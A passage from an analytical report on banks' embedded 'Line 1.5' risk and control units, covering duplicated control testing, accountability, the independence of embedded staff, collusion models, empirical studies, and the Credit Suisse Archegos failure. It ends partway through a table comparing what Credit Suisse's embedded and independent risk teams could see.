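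The nearest thing to a measurement of duplication is a survey of 26 institutions that ProSight ran with PwC. Half of them reported either minimal interaction between the first and second lines or "notable gaps/duplication" in testing. This is good evidence that the two lines often coordinate badly, but weak evidence that they duplicate tests, because the survey question was about coordination. The possible answers ran from "seamless" to "minimal coordination", and each described the gaps that remained without mentioning duplication. A gap is a control that nobody tests, not one that is tested twice.

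Some respondents clearly had little duplication. One said its first line had no testing protocol at all, and another said the second line did most of the testing. Others couldn't have known how much they had, because 35% in the same survey did not know what share of their controls were "common", meaning used by several parts of the bank. Such a bank might pay three teams to test the same identity check under three names. A central list of controls would help, and ORX (2026) found that 80% of firms in a project with 34 global institutions had or were building one.

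Duplicated controls are a separate problem from duplicated tests. A speaker at the 1LoD conference complained of "layered controls that are doing the same thing". For example, two supervisors at a bank might each review the same payments every evening. If the bank drops one of those reviews, it has one less chance to stop a bad payment, whereas dropping one of two tests of the review leaves the payments as safe as before but means the bank knows less about how well the review works.

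### When a second test adds information

Several people at the conference defended what they called "duplication by design". They argued that in critical areas both lines need expertise, because a risk function that doesn't understand a control can't challenge the people who run it. That is a good reason for both lines to employ such experts, but whether both should also test the control depends on what the second test looks at.

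If the clerks in the earlier example skip 2% of their phone calls to solicitors, the control unit's sample of 60 files has about a 30% chance of including none of the skipped calls. If the risk function rereads the same 60 files, the chance of overlooking the fault stays the same, because the skipped calls are in files that neither team has opened. If it draws 60 new files instead, the chance that both samples miss the fault falls to about 9%.

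Rereading is still useful for checking the tester, who may have misread a file or been too generous to a colleague. Fresh files won't catch a clerk who writes down calls he never made, because both teams will believe his notes. Comparing the notes with the phone system's records would expose him, even in the original 60 files.

Repeating every test takes a lot of staff time. Suppose the mortgage business has 300 controls and each takes 10 hours to test. If the control unit, the risk function and internal audit all test every control each year, they spend 9,000 hours. If the control unit tests all 300 and the other two teams each repeat only a fifth of the tests, they spend 3,000 + 600 + 600 = 4,200 hours. The bank saves 4,800 hours a year, roughly what three people work in that time.

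To see what it loses, suppose 15 of the 300 controls are faulty and each test has an 80% chance of detecting a fault. Suppose also that the two teams retest different controls, so 120 controls get a second test and 180 do not.

| | All three teams test everything | Two teams each repeat a fifth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours a year | 9,000 | 4,200 |
| Controls tested only once | 0 | 180 |
| Faulty controls missed, if the tests are independent | About 0.1 | About 2 |
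| Faulty controls missed, if every team rereads the same evidence | 3 | 3 |

If the teams' tests are independent, the cheaper arrangement misses about two more faulty controls a year, so the bank was spending about 2,500 hours, or £150,000 at £60 an hour, to find each of those extra faults. That is good value if the fault would let a fraudster steal hundreds of thousands of pounds, but poor value if it is a missing signature on a training record. If all three teams reread the same evidence, they all miss the same faults, and the extra 4,800 hours of work uncover nothing more. Most real cases probably fall between these two.

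The bank can limit the loss by repeating the tests where a failure would do the most damage. It should also repeat a few chosen at random, so that the control unit can't predict which of its work will go unchecked. Another drawback, which the table leaves out, is that 180 controls have been tested this year only by people who work for the head of mortgages.

### One manager, several questioners

The complaint about repeated questions reached the US Federal Reserve when banks commented on its *Proposed Supervisory Guidance* (2018) for large firms. In Goldman Sachs's letter (2018), chief risk officer Robin Vince objected that the guidance seemed to expect both business managers and the risk function to report to senior management on each business's risks. He warned that this could produce "competing risk reports", waste effort and confuse senior managers. He added that giving two groups the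 same process could weaken each group's sense of accountability. He wanted banks to be free to decide which tasks the business should do, subject to review and challenge by the risk function, and which tasks the risk function should do itself.

Goldman was asking its regulator for more freedom, and Vince gave no estimate of the extra work. His letter was about business managers and the risk function and did not mention control units inside the business, but it is relevant because such a unit would probably write the business's half of the two reports.

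Other banks objected that more teams would face examination, which is a different burden from one team answering the same question twice. *Fed's risk proposal puts banks on the defensive*, a Risk.net article from the same month, describes letters in which State Street and Credit Suisse criticised the Fed's broad definition of a "business line". Banks feared that this definition would expose back-office and technology teams to examination.

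Two reports on the same business are useful when they can differ. If the head of mortgages reports that fraud risk is stable and the risk function reports that it is rising, the chief executive knows that someone needs to investigate. If the risk function just copies the business's ratings into its own template, one report is enough. Vince's proposal would preserve useful disagreements, as long as the risk function's challenge reaches senior managers along with the business's report.

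A control unit can also reduce the number of questions. On the panel described in *Anticipating change*, Kevin Krueger of the New York Fed's markets group said a key part of the unit's job was to help the second line get the information it needs, which includes explaining to the business why the second line wants it. Kathleen Stack, HSBC's deputy head of US operational risk, described her bank's equivalent staff in similar terms in 2018. According to *Fed's risk proposal puts banks on the defensive*, she said they link the risk function to the people who own the risks, such as the head of mortgages.

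In the mortgage business, the manager of the payments desk could explain the phone-call procedure once to the control unit, which would pass the explanation on to the risk function and later to the auditors. This works only if they accept the explanation. If they ask her everything again, the unit has just added a third set of questions. The auditors should still pick their own files, because the unit could leave out the bad ones if it chose for them.

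### More staff, same losses?

Complaints about cost go back to at least 2017. That year, *The three lines of defence* reported that dealers found it expensive to embed risk controllers in the first line and thought it had left that line top-heavy. The article also cited ORX figures showing that 88 banks reported 347,498 losses from operational failures between 2011 and 2016, worth more than €200 billion in total, while many banks were adding control staff.

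The staff may still have been useful. The total includes some fines, which can arrive years after the misconduct, so a bank may have been paying in 2014 for what its salespeople did in 2006. Nobody knows how much the same banks would have lost without the new staff. A new control unit can also make the figures look worse at first, because it finds incidents that the business would never have logged.

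Hiring does seem to have followed penalties. The Star's *Banks trimming compliance staff as US$321bil in fines abate* (2017) reported that, for the first time since the financial crisis, global banks were cutting the staff who detect wrongdoing, as fines declined and software took over some of the work. Royal Bank of Scotland was preparing to cut up to 2,000 jobs checking new customers. Many of these compliance staff would not count as Line 1.5, but the cuts suggest that banks hired partly to satisfy regulators. The staff may still have prevented losses, and the decline in fines could be a sign that they did.

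Some of the growth in the first line replaced work in banks' risk functions. McKinsey found that the number of credit risk staff in those functions fell by 7% a year between 2020 and 2023, partly because of automation and partly because the first line was doing more. Counting only first-line staff would miss this decline. Total spending on risk functions stayed about the same.

American banks now make a broader version of the complaint, aimed at procedural requirements in general. In March 2026 the Financial Services Forum (2026), a trade group for the largest US banks, asked the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, to rescind its guidelines on how large banks govern risk. The group said "box-checking" discouraged innovation, distracted boards and managers from strategy, and added undue cost. Its members would save money if the regulator agreed.

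Some banks, however, say that a 1.5 line responds faster to risk, according to Risk.net's *Risk management overhauls juggle speed and independence*. This is plausible, since a specialist who sits beside the payments desk will hear about a new fraud before someone at head office does. But these banks are judging units they chose to create. A proper test would compare similar businesses with and without a unit over several years, counting only losses from mistakes made after the unit arrived. Without such a test, the cost of these units is much better established than whether they raise or lower losses.

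### Whose risk is it?

The most serious complaint is that a control unit makes it easier for managers to stop thinking about risk. *Whose Line Is It Anyway?*, a 2015 paper by Daisley, McGuire and two other Oliver Wyman consultants, lists five signs that a firm has adopted the three lines model only in name. One is that people disagree about who does what, and the paper's examples of "worrying words" include "We play more of a line 1 B role here". The paper links this confusion to teams that hold first-line and second-line roles at once, and to "assurance safety blanket" teams, which managers set up to provide assurances for regulators because they don't trust the rest of the model.

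The other signs are a model too abstract to appear in job descriptions, reluctance to settle difficult cases, arrangements that nobody has updated for years, and important tasks without an owner. Daisley and colleagues thought a firm with these signs would pay for redundant roles and let people avoid accountability where the boundaries between roles are unclear.

Oliver Wyman's 2015 list draws on experience with clients and gives no data, and the firm sells the remedy. The list is also less hostile to Line 1.5 than it first appears. A team that plays "more of" a 1B role is a worry because the phrase is vague, and the team may not know what its role is. By 2026 Oliver Wyman was using "Line 1B" as an ordinary name for these units and advising banks on how to run them. A bank that has written down which tasks the unit does and who owns each risk has dealt with most of what the 2015 list warns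 about.

Edward Sankey, a former chair of the Institute of Operational Risk, said in *The three lines of defence* that first-line managers often feel spending time on what looks like compliance work demotivates their staff, so they let the second line "pick up the slack". Commonwealth Bank's managers did this for years. Managers may find it even more convenient to leave the work to a control unit, since it is nearby and its head can't easily refuse.

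Donna Turner, a consultant with 22 years in financial services, wrote in *Three lines of defence* (2022) that moving staff from the second line into the first can win a business's support for risk management. But it can also let managers pass on their responsibility, and the staff may become so friendly with the business that they miss or ignore problems. Some firms therefore prefer to keep the specialists in the second line and divide it in two, with one part reviewing controls and the other in charge of policy.

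Anna Hardwick, who ran a control unit at HSBC, accepted much of the criticism when she spoke on the *Anticipating change* panel. She said such a subgroup always risked causing "a drain of accountability from the first line". She thought a bank could avoid this if it knew the danger and was clear about who was accountable for what. The unit could then make sure that key checks happened and hold the rest of the first line to account. Hardwick had an interest in defending units like her own, so her admission that the risk exists is more persuasive than her claim that banks can avoid it. David Canter-McMillan, who headed operational risk at the New York Fed, told the same panel that these frameworks most often went wrong because roles were unclear.

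An outsider could check whether a bank meets Hardwick's condition by watching who answers when something fails. Suppose the three missing phone calls come up at the mortgage business's risk committee. If the head of mortgages explains what went wrong and says when she will have fixed it, she still owns the risk. If she instead leaves the head of the control unit to answer, she has handed the risk to that unit, even if it is still part of her job description.

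### What banks changed in 2025 and 2026

Many banks have wholly or partly merged their testing teams to reduce duplication. According to PwC's analysts in ProSight's *Sustainable, Lower-Cost Risk Controls Testing Calls for Expediting Automation*, these banks say the change made testing more efficient and consistent. The article gives no figures for hours saved or for faults found and missed.

Centralising control testing may make the accountability problem worse. PwC's presentation of the survey lists greater accountability as an advantage of leaving the tests in the business. One drawback it lists for a central team is that businesses may seem to have given up control over testing. So a bank that saves thousands of hours by centralising could leave its managers thinking that control testing is head office's concern.

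Banks could automate more of their controls. In ProSight's survey, 69% of institutions said that fewer than a fifth of their controls were automated. PwC estimated in its presentation that AI and other software could save between 25% and 90% of the time, depending on the stage of the work, but PwC sells such projects. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, October 2026) advises treating banks' claims about AI with caution, since there is no clear way to define adoption or measure the return.

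Barclays announced in October 2026 that it would cut 5,000 jobs, about 5% of its workforce, as it expanded its use of AI. Cameron (2026), in *AI is coming for bankers*, reports that 60% of the cuts would come from support functions, where executives expected to need fewer software developers. The executives did not mention control staff, so we can't tell from the announcement whether Barclays thinks it has too many of them.

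Lloyds had been more direct in 2024, when its chief risk officer told staff that two-thirds of executives believed risk management was blocking progress, according to The Irish Times' *Lloyds Bank axes risk staff after executives complain they are a blocker* (2024). Proactive Investors' *Lloyds Banking cutting jobs in risk management department* reported that, after new roles were counted, the net reduction was only 45 jobs. These figures don't show whether executives complained because the risk function wasted their time or because it stopped them from doing things they shouldn't do.

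The Australian bank ANZ cut jobs and built up Line 1B at the same time. It had earlier proposed to make 214 roles in its central risk department redundant, apparently in November 2023, according to the Finance Sector Union's *Major changes across ANZ Group Risk Department*. In April 2025 it gave APRA a formal undertaking to repair its management of non-financial risk. The cuts can't have originally caused the weaknesses, because ANZ's own review identified them in 2018. New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2025), reported that when ANZ announced more job cuts in September 2025, its chief executive said the bank was "eliminating duplication and complexity" while improving its management of non-financial risk. ANZ later said it would direct more resources to managing that risk.

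Promontory's *Independent Review of Australia and New Zealand Bank's Root Cause Remediation Plan* (2026) explains why ANZ wanted more of these specialists. An independent expert had found that the control teams in its businesses had inconsistent mandates and structures, and that the risk function sometimes provided little challenge. ANZ responded by designing a standard structure for its Line 1B teams and creating a general manager role for non-financial risk in each division. In later reviews, Promontory will consider whether the bank keeps the Line 1A and Line 1B roles distinct. This approach is close to Hardwick's advice to keep the units but make clear who is accountable.

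It is too early to know whether this has worked. By the end of March 2026, ANZ had submitted only two of its 58 planned design tasks to Promontory for review, and it was struggling to recruit specialists quickly enough. It had not yet defined several of the measures it would use to judge the programme. Promontory wanted the second line to check whether the bank's risks had fallen, as well as whether staff had finished their tasks.

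## Can risk staff who report to the business challenge it?

ANZ's reforms may clarify what its Line 1B staff are supposed to do, but they can't ensure that a specialist will tell her boss something the boss doesn't want to hear.

In the mortgage business, a control specialist who sits near the payments team may hear the same day that clerks have stopped phoning solicitors. She also knows that the head of mortgages has promised the board a record quarter and will write her appraisal in December. A risk officer at head office could report the missing calls with much less to fear, but might not learn of them until the next round of testing. A bank that moves its risk staff closer to the business usually gives up some of their independence for better access to information.

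### Noticing problems and reporting them

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a business has 100 serious problems over several years. Embedded staff notice 80 of them and escalate 40% of those, so senior management hears about 32. A remote team notices only 50 but escalates 90% of those, so senior management hears about 45, which is 13 more than it hears about from embedded staff.

The embedded team would catch up if it escalated 45 of the 80 problems it notices, or about 56%. Better access alone would not be enough, because even if the team noticed all 100 problems, it would escalate only 40 at its current rate.

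A bank would struggle to measure the real rates, because nobody can count the problems that no one noticed. The example also leaves out informal fixes and speed. Talking to the right manager may fix some of the 48 problems that the embedded staff notice but don't escalate. If it fixes more than 13, the embedded team has dealt with more problems than the remote team has reported. Embedded staff may also act sooner, which matters a great deal if a fraudster is already emailing the payments desk.

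However, the example treats all serious problems as equal, and the ones a specialist keeps to herself may be those that would most embarrass her boss. It also ignores false alarms. If a remote team escalates every oddity it finds, executives may stop reading its reports.

Reports don't always lead to action. Kaplan and Mikes (2016), in *Risk Management*, concluded from studies of many man-made disasters that warning signs had repeatedly been available beforehand. They thought organisations found it harder to act on ambiguous evidence than to collect it. If that is right, one report from someone the head of mortgages trusts could lead to more action than several from someone she ignores.

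### How a business can influence its own specialists

The 40% in the example depends on what embedded staff stand to lose. A manager can affect that in several ways, often without meaning to.

Whether control staff can challenge the business depends first on who appoints them. If the head of mortgages chooses an agreeable person to run her control unit, she may never need to put pressure on anyone. Letting the chief risk officer interview candidates and comment on them changes little unless he can also reject them.

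Pay can discourage challenge through the boss's judgement or through a formula. The head of mortgages might mark down a specialist who delayed a product launch. Even if the head is fair, a specialist whose bonus depends on the business's profits loses money by delaying something profitable. Pay may also affect what people notice. In *Incentivizing calculated risk-taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2012) ran an experiment with commercial bank loan officers and found that those with strong incentives to approve loans systematically inflated the internal ratings they gave. These were lenders, not control staff, but a specialist with a similar bonus might also come to see fewer problems. In the example, that would reduce the 80% as well as the 40%.

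The prospect of promotion is a slower influence. Most of the better-paid jobs near a control specialist are in the business, and she knows which managers fill them, so she may keep quiet about problems even if nobody offers her a job for doing so. A bank can weaken this influence by giving her a good career in the risk function, where managers should value a record of awkward findings.

The head of mortgages can also weaken the unit through its budget, without criticising anyone's work. If she freezes hiring and the team falls from twelve people to eight, it will test fewer controls, even if every report it writes is honest.

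Friendship and loyalty are harder to regulate. A specialist who eats lunch with the payments manager every day may give him another month to fix a fault, and she may be right to. If she helped design the failing control, reporting the failure also means admitting her own mistake. Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, cites research by Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini which found that loan officers who had covered a borrower for years were reluctant to report bad news because it reflected badly on their earlier judgement. Rotating the officers helped. Rotating control specialists might help too, but each move loses some of the local knowledge that justified embedding them.

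The last channel is control of information. The remote team is usually more exposed to this because managers choose which files to send it and how to describe them. Berg also cites work by Brown and colleagues, who found that loan officers responded to internal risk controls by inflating "soft" information, meaning judgements about a borrower that are hard to verify. It is harder to mislead a specialist at the next desk, but colleagues may stop inviting her to meetings if she gains a reputation for reporting everything.

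Having the specialist report primarily to the chief risk officer would therefore reduce the business's control over her appointment, pay and budget. It would do less to reduce the influence of her friendships with colleagues in the business, and she might find it harder to learn what the business is doing.

### Favours, bonuses and vetoes

Economists have studied some of these influences as a kind of collusion. Tirole (1986), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, modelled an organisation with an owner, a worker, and a supervisor who watches the worker for the owner. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of something the worker wants to hide. He can conceal the proof but can't forge it, and the worker can offer him a favour for concealing it.

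The bank can prevent the deal by making an honest report worth at least as much to the specialist as the favour. Suppose a report about the missing phone calls would cost the head of mortgages £50,000 of her bonus. She would gain by trading any favour that cost her less for the specialist's silence, so the bank must either make reporting worth about £50,000 to the specialist or reduce what the head of mortgages loses when someone finds a fault. The second option is cheaper, which is a reason not to punish managers too harshly for problems that their own staff report.

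Tirole assumed that both sides would keep their bargain, even though no court would enforce it. That assumption is more realistic for two people who will work together for years than for a manager and a reviewer who rarely meet.

Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) later extended the model in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* to include a supervisor who accepts a favour in return for not looking in the first place. They found that the owner can ignore this danger when monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply. Slow manual testing of loan files hardly meets that condition. An auditor who asked to see a control unit's findings could also miss a secret agreement to leave one desk alone, because the unit would have no findings about that desk to hide.

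Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009), in *Financial Risk Management*, asked when a risk manager with a veto fails to restrain a trader. In their model, the trader proposes one of two assets, and both people see evidence about which is more likely to pay off. The riskier asset has a larger possible gain and a larger possible loss. The trader shares in gains but not in losses, so she is drawn to the riskier asset even when the evidence favours the safer one.

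The risk manager approves a trade only if he expects it to benefit him by more than the cost of the capital it ties up. He is therefore more likely to reject a trade that goes against the evidence. The trader earns nothing from a rejected trade, which gives her a reason to propose the better one. When the evidence favours the safer asset, she will propose it if

*chance it succeeds × chance of approval × her bonus*

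is larger for the safer asset than for the riskier one.

To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose the evidence is right 70% of the time and the trader gets a £100,000 bonus if the safer asset succeeds. The risk manager values any successful trade at £100,000, and the cost of capital is equally likely to be anything between zero and £100,000. He therefore approves 70% of trades that have a 70% chance of success, and 30% of those that have a 30% chance. The trader's expected bonus from the safer asset is 0.7 × 0.7 × £100,000 = £49,000. Her expected bonus from the riskier asset is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the bonus she would get if it succeeded. She will propose the riskier asset only if that bonus is more than about £544,000.

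The table shows how this figure changes under other arrangements. A higher figure means the bank is better protected.

| Arrangement | Bonus above which the trader proposes the wrong asset |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody has to approve the trade | £233,000 |
| A risk manager who gains equally from either asset must approve it | £544,000 |
| The risk manager gains twice as much if the riskier asset succeeds | £272,000 |
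| The risk manager gains equally from either, but the trader can offer him favours | £367,000 |

In the third row, the bank has a risk manager with a full veto but is only slightly safer than it would be with no risk manager. That is a strong argument against tying a control specialist's bonus to the profits of the business she checks.

Favours do less damage in this example, but they still matter. With a £400,000 bonus at stake, the veto alone would deter the trader from proposing the riskier asset. A favour worth £45,000 to the risk manager would raise his chance of approving that asset from 30% to 75% and leave the trader better off. Landier and colleagues were thinking of favours such as a lucrative job on the trading floor. They mention Jérôme Kerviel, who had worked in the back office of the French bank Société Générale before his unauthorised trades cost it about €5 billion. His move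 shows that control staff can go on to trading jobs, though it isn't evidence of a favour.

The risk manager fails in every row if the trading bonus is large enough, and Landier and colleagues found that he also becomes less effective when the assets get riskier. They suggest that when a trade goes against the evidence, the bank should raise the cost of capital that the risk manager has to weigh, which gives him a stronger reason to reject the trade. In the model, a large enough increase always leads the trader to propose the better asset. But this method works poorly if the evidence is weak or if market prices understate the risk, as they did before the 2008 crisis. The Swiss bank UBS had not tried it. UBS's own report on its losses said the bank passed its cheap funding on to its businesses without adjusting for what they did with it.

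Two of the model's assumptions limit what we can learn from it about Line 1.5. In the model, the risk manager can veto a trade, but a real control unit can often stop only what its boss lets it stop. The model also assumes that the trader and the risk manager see the same evidence, so the risk manager would gain nothing by sitting closer to the trader. We can therefore use the model to explain how independence fails, but not to work out how much independence a bank should give up for better access.

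### Distant reviewers with a veto

Berg studied risk managers who could veto loans, using 76,372 mortgage applications to a large European bank between February 2008 and September 2011. The bank's loan officers had incentives to lend as much as possible. Its risk managers received a fixed salary and took the blame if too many borrowers defaulted. Loan officers could approve safer applications themselves but needed a risk manager's approval for those beyond a set threshold, which was based on the credit rating and the size of the loan relative to the home's value.

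Applications just on either side of the threshold were very similar, so their outcomes can be compared. From May 2009, for loans of 90% to 100% of a home's value, loan officers could approve applications rated 1 to 5 on their own, while those rated 6 to 8 went to a risk manager. (A higher number means a worse rating.) Among the loans the bank granted, 4.36% of those rated 5 defaulted within two years, compared with 2.54% of those rated 6. There was no such drop between ratings 5 and 6 before May 2009, when both groups could get a loan without a risk manager's approval.

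Some loan officers changed their figures to keep an application on their side of the threshold. Berg could see their original entries, and the effect remained large after he corrected for the changes. *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015), the published version, reports that involving a risk manager cut default rates by more than 50%.

The risk managers achieved this while approving about 80% of applications. Rejections alone could have cut the default rate from 5% to 2.5% only if about 15% of the rejected loans would have defaulted. That is possible, but loan officers may also have prepared better applications because they knew someone would check them. In slides for a talk in Chicago, Berg compared the risk manager to the devil's advocate, the Catholic Church official who argued against making a candidate a saint. The advocate knew no more than anyone else, and the Church rarely rejected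 a candidate, but his presence kept the proposers careful. Berg also found that the effect was about as large for experienced loan officers as for inexperienced ones, which suggests that the risk managers' incentives mattered more than their expertise.

All of these risk managers worked in one city and never spoke to borrowers. They read electronic copies of the documents and contacted loan officers by phone and email. They were still useful at that distance, at least for mortgages, where the file contains much of what a reviewer needs. Distance would be more of a handicap for a problem such as the missing phone calls, which a clerk can hide by writing a false note. Each risk manager also always dealt with the same branches and could learn which loan officers to trust, which provided some of the benefits of closeness.

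These reviewers also faced some pressure. Berg describes an implicit commitment to accept a certain share of applications, which kept them from rejecting everything.

### Chief risk officers with status

Another approach is to compare whole banks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large, publicly listed American bank holding companies from the mid-1990s to 2010. For each year they built an index of the strength of the bank's risk function from six facts:

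- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the chief risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

A bank's "tail risk" was its average share-price loss on the worst 5% of trading days each year. The average was 4.7%. When a bank scored one standard deviation higher on the index, its tail risk the next year was 5.4% to 13.2% lower, depending on the statistical method. For an average bank, that is equivalent to losing 4.1% to 4.4% on a very bad day instead of 4.7%. Banks with stronger risk functions before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it.

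It is hard to tell whether the risk officers caused this, because cautious banks may both take fewer risks and give their risk officers more status. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for that explanation. Banks that did badly in the 1998 Russian crisis had weaker risk functions in later years and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. The link with tail risk remained when they compared each bank only with itself over time, but they thought that a bank's changing appetite for risk probably explained part of the result.

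Stronger oversight could also lead banks to take more risk. *Causal impact of risk oversight function on bank risk*, a 2019 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, uses the Dodd-Frank Act, America's main banking law after the financial crisis, as a natural experiment to study the effect of requiring banks to have risk committees and chief risk officers. It raises the possibility that some banks took more risk afterwards because they felt more confident with someone watching.

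Berg compared loans that a separate risk manager reviewed with loans that had no such review, and Ellul and Yerramilli measured the status of the head of risk. Neither study compared a Line 1.5 unit with a second-line team. A bank could score well on Ellul and Yerramilli's index whether its risk staff all worked at head office or hundreds of them were spread through the businesses. *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015), a literature review, reports that researchers generally favour a strong and independent risk function, partly because so many people across a bank take risks. That supports having risk staff who can say no, but it also supports placing some of them where people make decisions about risk.

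### Too independent to matter

A chief risk officer at a British retail bank complained of inheriting a risk function that had been "so independent as to be totally irrelevant". Its staff wrote up risks after the event and criticised what the business had already done. The remark comes from *How do risk managers become influential?* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2015), a five-year study of risk managers at two British banks, and is quoted by Kaplan and Mikes.

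Hall and colleagues studied how the risk managers built personal connections with decision-makers and adopted and reworked tools for presenting risk. At the bank where the chief risk officer made that complaint, scenario planning and face-to-face quarterly reviews helped the risk function influence business decisions. A reporting line protects risk managers who raise concerns, but it doesn't ensure that decision-makers listen to them. In the mortgage business, the specialist might have more influence with a one-page forecast of fraud losses that the head of mortgages uses in her own planning than with a fifty-page report. But the specialist may then start to soften the forecast so that her boss keeps using it.

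JP Morgan's private bank, which manages money for wealthy clients, put risk managers among its portfolio managers in 2007. *Managing Risks* (Kaplan and Mikes, 2012) reports that these risk managers answered to both business executives and a central, independent risk function. One of them, Gregoriy Zhikarev, described portfolio managers who brought him three trades without realising that all three added to the same kind of risk. Nine times out of ten, he said, the manager did not want to add to that risk three times, and they redesigned the trades together.

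This shows the value of access, because a remote team might have found the problem only after the trades had gone through. But in those nine cases the risk manager was telling colleagues something they were glad to know. The test of whether embedded staff can challenge the business is the tenth case, where the portfolio manager understands the risk and wants the trade anyway. The article doesn't describe such a case. Kaplan and Mikes say the main danger is that embedded risk managers "go native" and become deal makers instead of questioning deals. They make the senior risk officer, and ultimately the chief executive, responsible for preventing this.

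NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds unmanned spacecraft, instead has a board of independent technical experts who challenge each project's engineers and decide how much money and time the project must hold in reserve. A small extension of an earlier mission needs a financial reserve of 10% to 20%, while a component that has never worked even on Earth might need 50% to 75%. JPL has delayed or cancelled projects that couldn't fund their reserves.

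The board needs to meet only once or twice a year, because the laws of physics don't change during a project. An investment bank's risks can change with a single trade. In their 2016 article, Kaplan and Mikes conclude that the frequency of risk reviews should match how quickly the risks change. By that standard, the mortgage business could leave its rules on checking income to a remote team that reviews them twice a year. Payment fraud changes faster, so a specialist near the desk makes more sense.

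The banks they studied used both designs, with embedded risk managers to advise the business and a separate independent group to oversee it. J.P. Morgan's asset management business still lists "Embedded Risk" and "Independent Risk" as separate functions. In the earlier example, a bank with both teams would hear about roughly 63 of the 100 problems if the two teams' reports were statistically independent, but only 45 if the embedded staff never escalated anything that the remote team had missed. A second team may also make the first more candid, because staying silent about a fault is dangerous when someone else may find it later.

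These cases show what can work but not how often it does, because for the 2016 article Kaplan and Mikes chose organisations whose risk management had lasted at least five years and had top management's active support. A control specialist with a supportive chief executive is in a much stronger position than one without, whichever line she belongs to.

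## What do investigated failures show about embedded risk staff?

Investigators have studied three failures in which specialists worked inside the business they were supposed to restrain. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in 2021 when one client, the investment firm Archegos, couldn't pay what it owed. Wells Fargo's branch staff opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Boeing's 737 MAX crashed twice after Boeing employees, acting for the American aviation regulator, had helped to certify it. Investigators could read internal documents and question the people involved, so their findings about embedded staff are more detailed than any survey's, but they investigated only because something had gone badly wrong.

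### Archegos and its shrinking deposit

Archegos managed the private fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager in New York. It was a client of Prime Services, the Credit Suisse division that financed hedge funds, and by 2020 it was using the bank mainly to bet that a small number of shares would rise. It placed most of these bets through total return swaps. In these swaps, the bank pays the client any gain on a block of shares, and the client pays the bank any loss. The bank usually buys the same shares, so it breaks even whichever way the price moves. It loses money only if the client stops paying and the shares fall before the bank can sell them. The client leaves a deposit, called margin, to cover that loss.

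The fullest account of what happened is Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), for which the law firm Paul, Weiss held more than 80 interviews on behalf of a committee of directors. Archegos's margin on its swaps averaged 20% until 2019, when it asked for better terms and the bank cut the standard rate to 7.5%. The cut looked reasonable because Archegos's swaps at the time were mostly bets on falling prices, which partly offset the shares it had bought with the bank's loans.

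But the margin did not change with the share price. Archegos would put down $7.5 million on $100 million of shares, and if the shares doubled in value, its margin would still be $7.5 million, less than 4% of what the shares were worth. By September 2020 the average margin had fallen to 5.9%. About two-thirds of the swaps by then were bets on rising prices, so the argument for a low rate no longer applied.

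In March 2021 the shares fell and Archegos ran out of cash. The bank lost more than 340 times the $16 million it had earned from Archegos in 2020.

### The risk team inside the business

Prime Services had its own risk team, Prime Services Risk, whose head reported to the head of the division. The team approved the margin that traders charged, ran stress tests on clients' portfolios, checked that clients stayed within their limits, and told clients when they had to post more margin. Approving margin was part of making a trade, which made the team's analysts similar to the underwriters who countersign large mortgages, but their other duties were ordinary Line 1.5 work.

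In February 2020 the head of the team died in an accident. The division's two co-heads and the head of equities replaced him with a managing director who had spent 13 years in sales and marketing on the bank's swaps trading platform. He had never held a risk job, and he had to learn this one largely from junior colleagues. He had also covered Archegos for several years as a salesman, when his job was to keep it happy. He remained the division's main contact with Archegos, even though he now had to demand more money from it.

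The rest of the team had changed too. In January 2017 its American staff had two managing directors, four directors and three vice-presidents. Four years later it had one managing director, four directors, one vice-president and two associates. The team was only one person smaller, but most of those with senior titles had less risk experience than people in such posts used to have.

The analyst who covered Archegos had looked after 15 to 20 clients in an earlier client-services job. When he moved to the risk team in 2015, he took on about 100, which would allow about 24 minutes for each in a 40-hour week. The two jobs were different, so the client counts don't measure how much his workload grew.

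Even so, from November 2019 until Archegos collapsed, the team's weekly update for senior managers listed it among four to six clients that needed attention. Both co-heads and the head of equities received the update. Neither co-head claimed any particular familiarity with Archegos before the default. The New York co-head said he wasn't responsible for the swaps business, and the London co-head said his colleague was in charge of everything in the United States. The committee where they used to meet the head of the risk team stopped meeting in 2020.

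The traders left credit risk entirely to the risk team and did not check whether a client was over its limits before they traded. Critics of Line 1.5 units warn that managers will stop thinking about risk once specialists are there to do it for them, as happened on this desk.

The analyst did better than his boss. He pushed for margin that would rise when a client's bets were skewed in one direction. In February 2021 he warned that if one of Archegos's big holdings ran into trouble, all its brokers would try to sell at once. On 12 March he told a trader to hold off on renewing more than $13 billion of Archegos's swaps. A junior employee in another team had already booked the renewal, and a second trader, who seems not to have known about the instruction, approved it. This didn't affect the loss, because the old swaps would have run to the end of March anyway, but it is a discouraging example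 of how an embedded specialist's instruction can fail to stop a trade.

The team's new head tended to soften or delay such measures. In February 2021 software engineers told him that Archegos would owe another $3 billion if its swaps came under the same rules as its ordinary share loans. The investigators found no evidence that he passed this figure to the independent risk function. He asked the analyst for gentler rules, which would have required about $1.3 billion, and Archegos ignored the proposal. Even $3 billion would have covered little more than half of the eventual loss, though Archegos might have responded to such a demand by cutting its bets or moving them elsewhere.

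### What each team couldn't see

Credit Suisse also had a second-line team, Credit Risk Management, which was independent of Prime Services. It rated each client and set two main limits. One capped potential exposure, an estimate of the most the bank could lose if the client defaulted, ignoring the worst 5% of cases. The other capped the loss in a severe stock market crash.

At Credit Suisse, the team inside the business and the team outside it each had information that the other lacked.

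| Information | Risk team in the business | Independent credit team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual holdings at Credit Suisse | Yes | Only totals, unless it asked the business |
| Own stress tests on a client's portfolio | Yes | No, it had to ask the business to run them |
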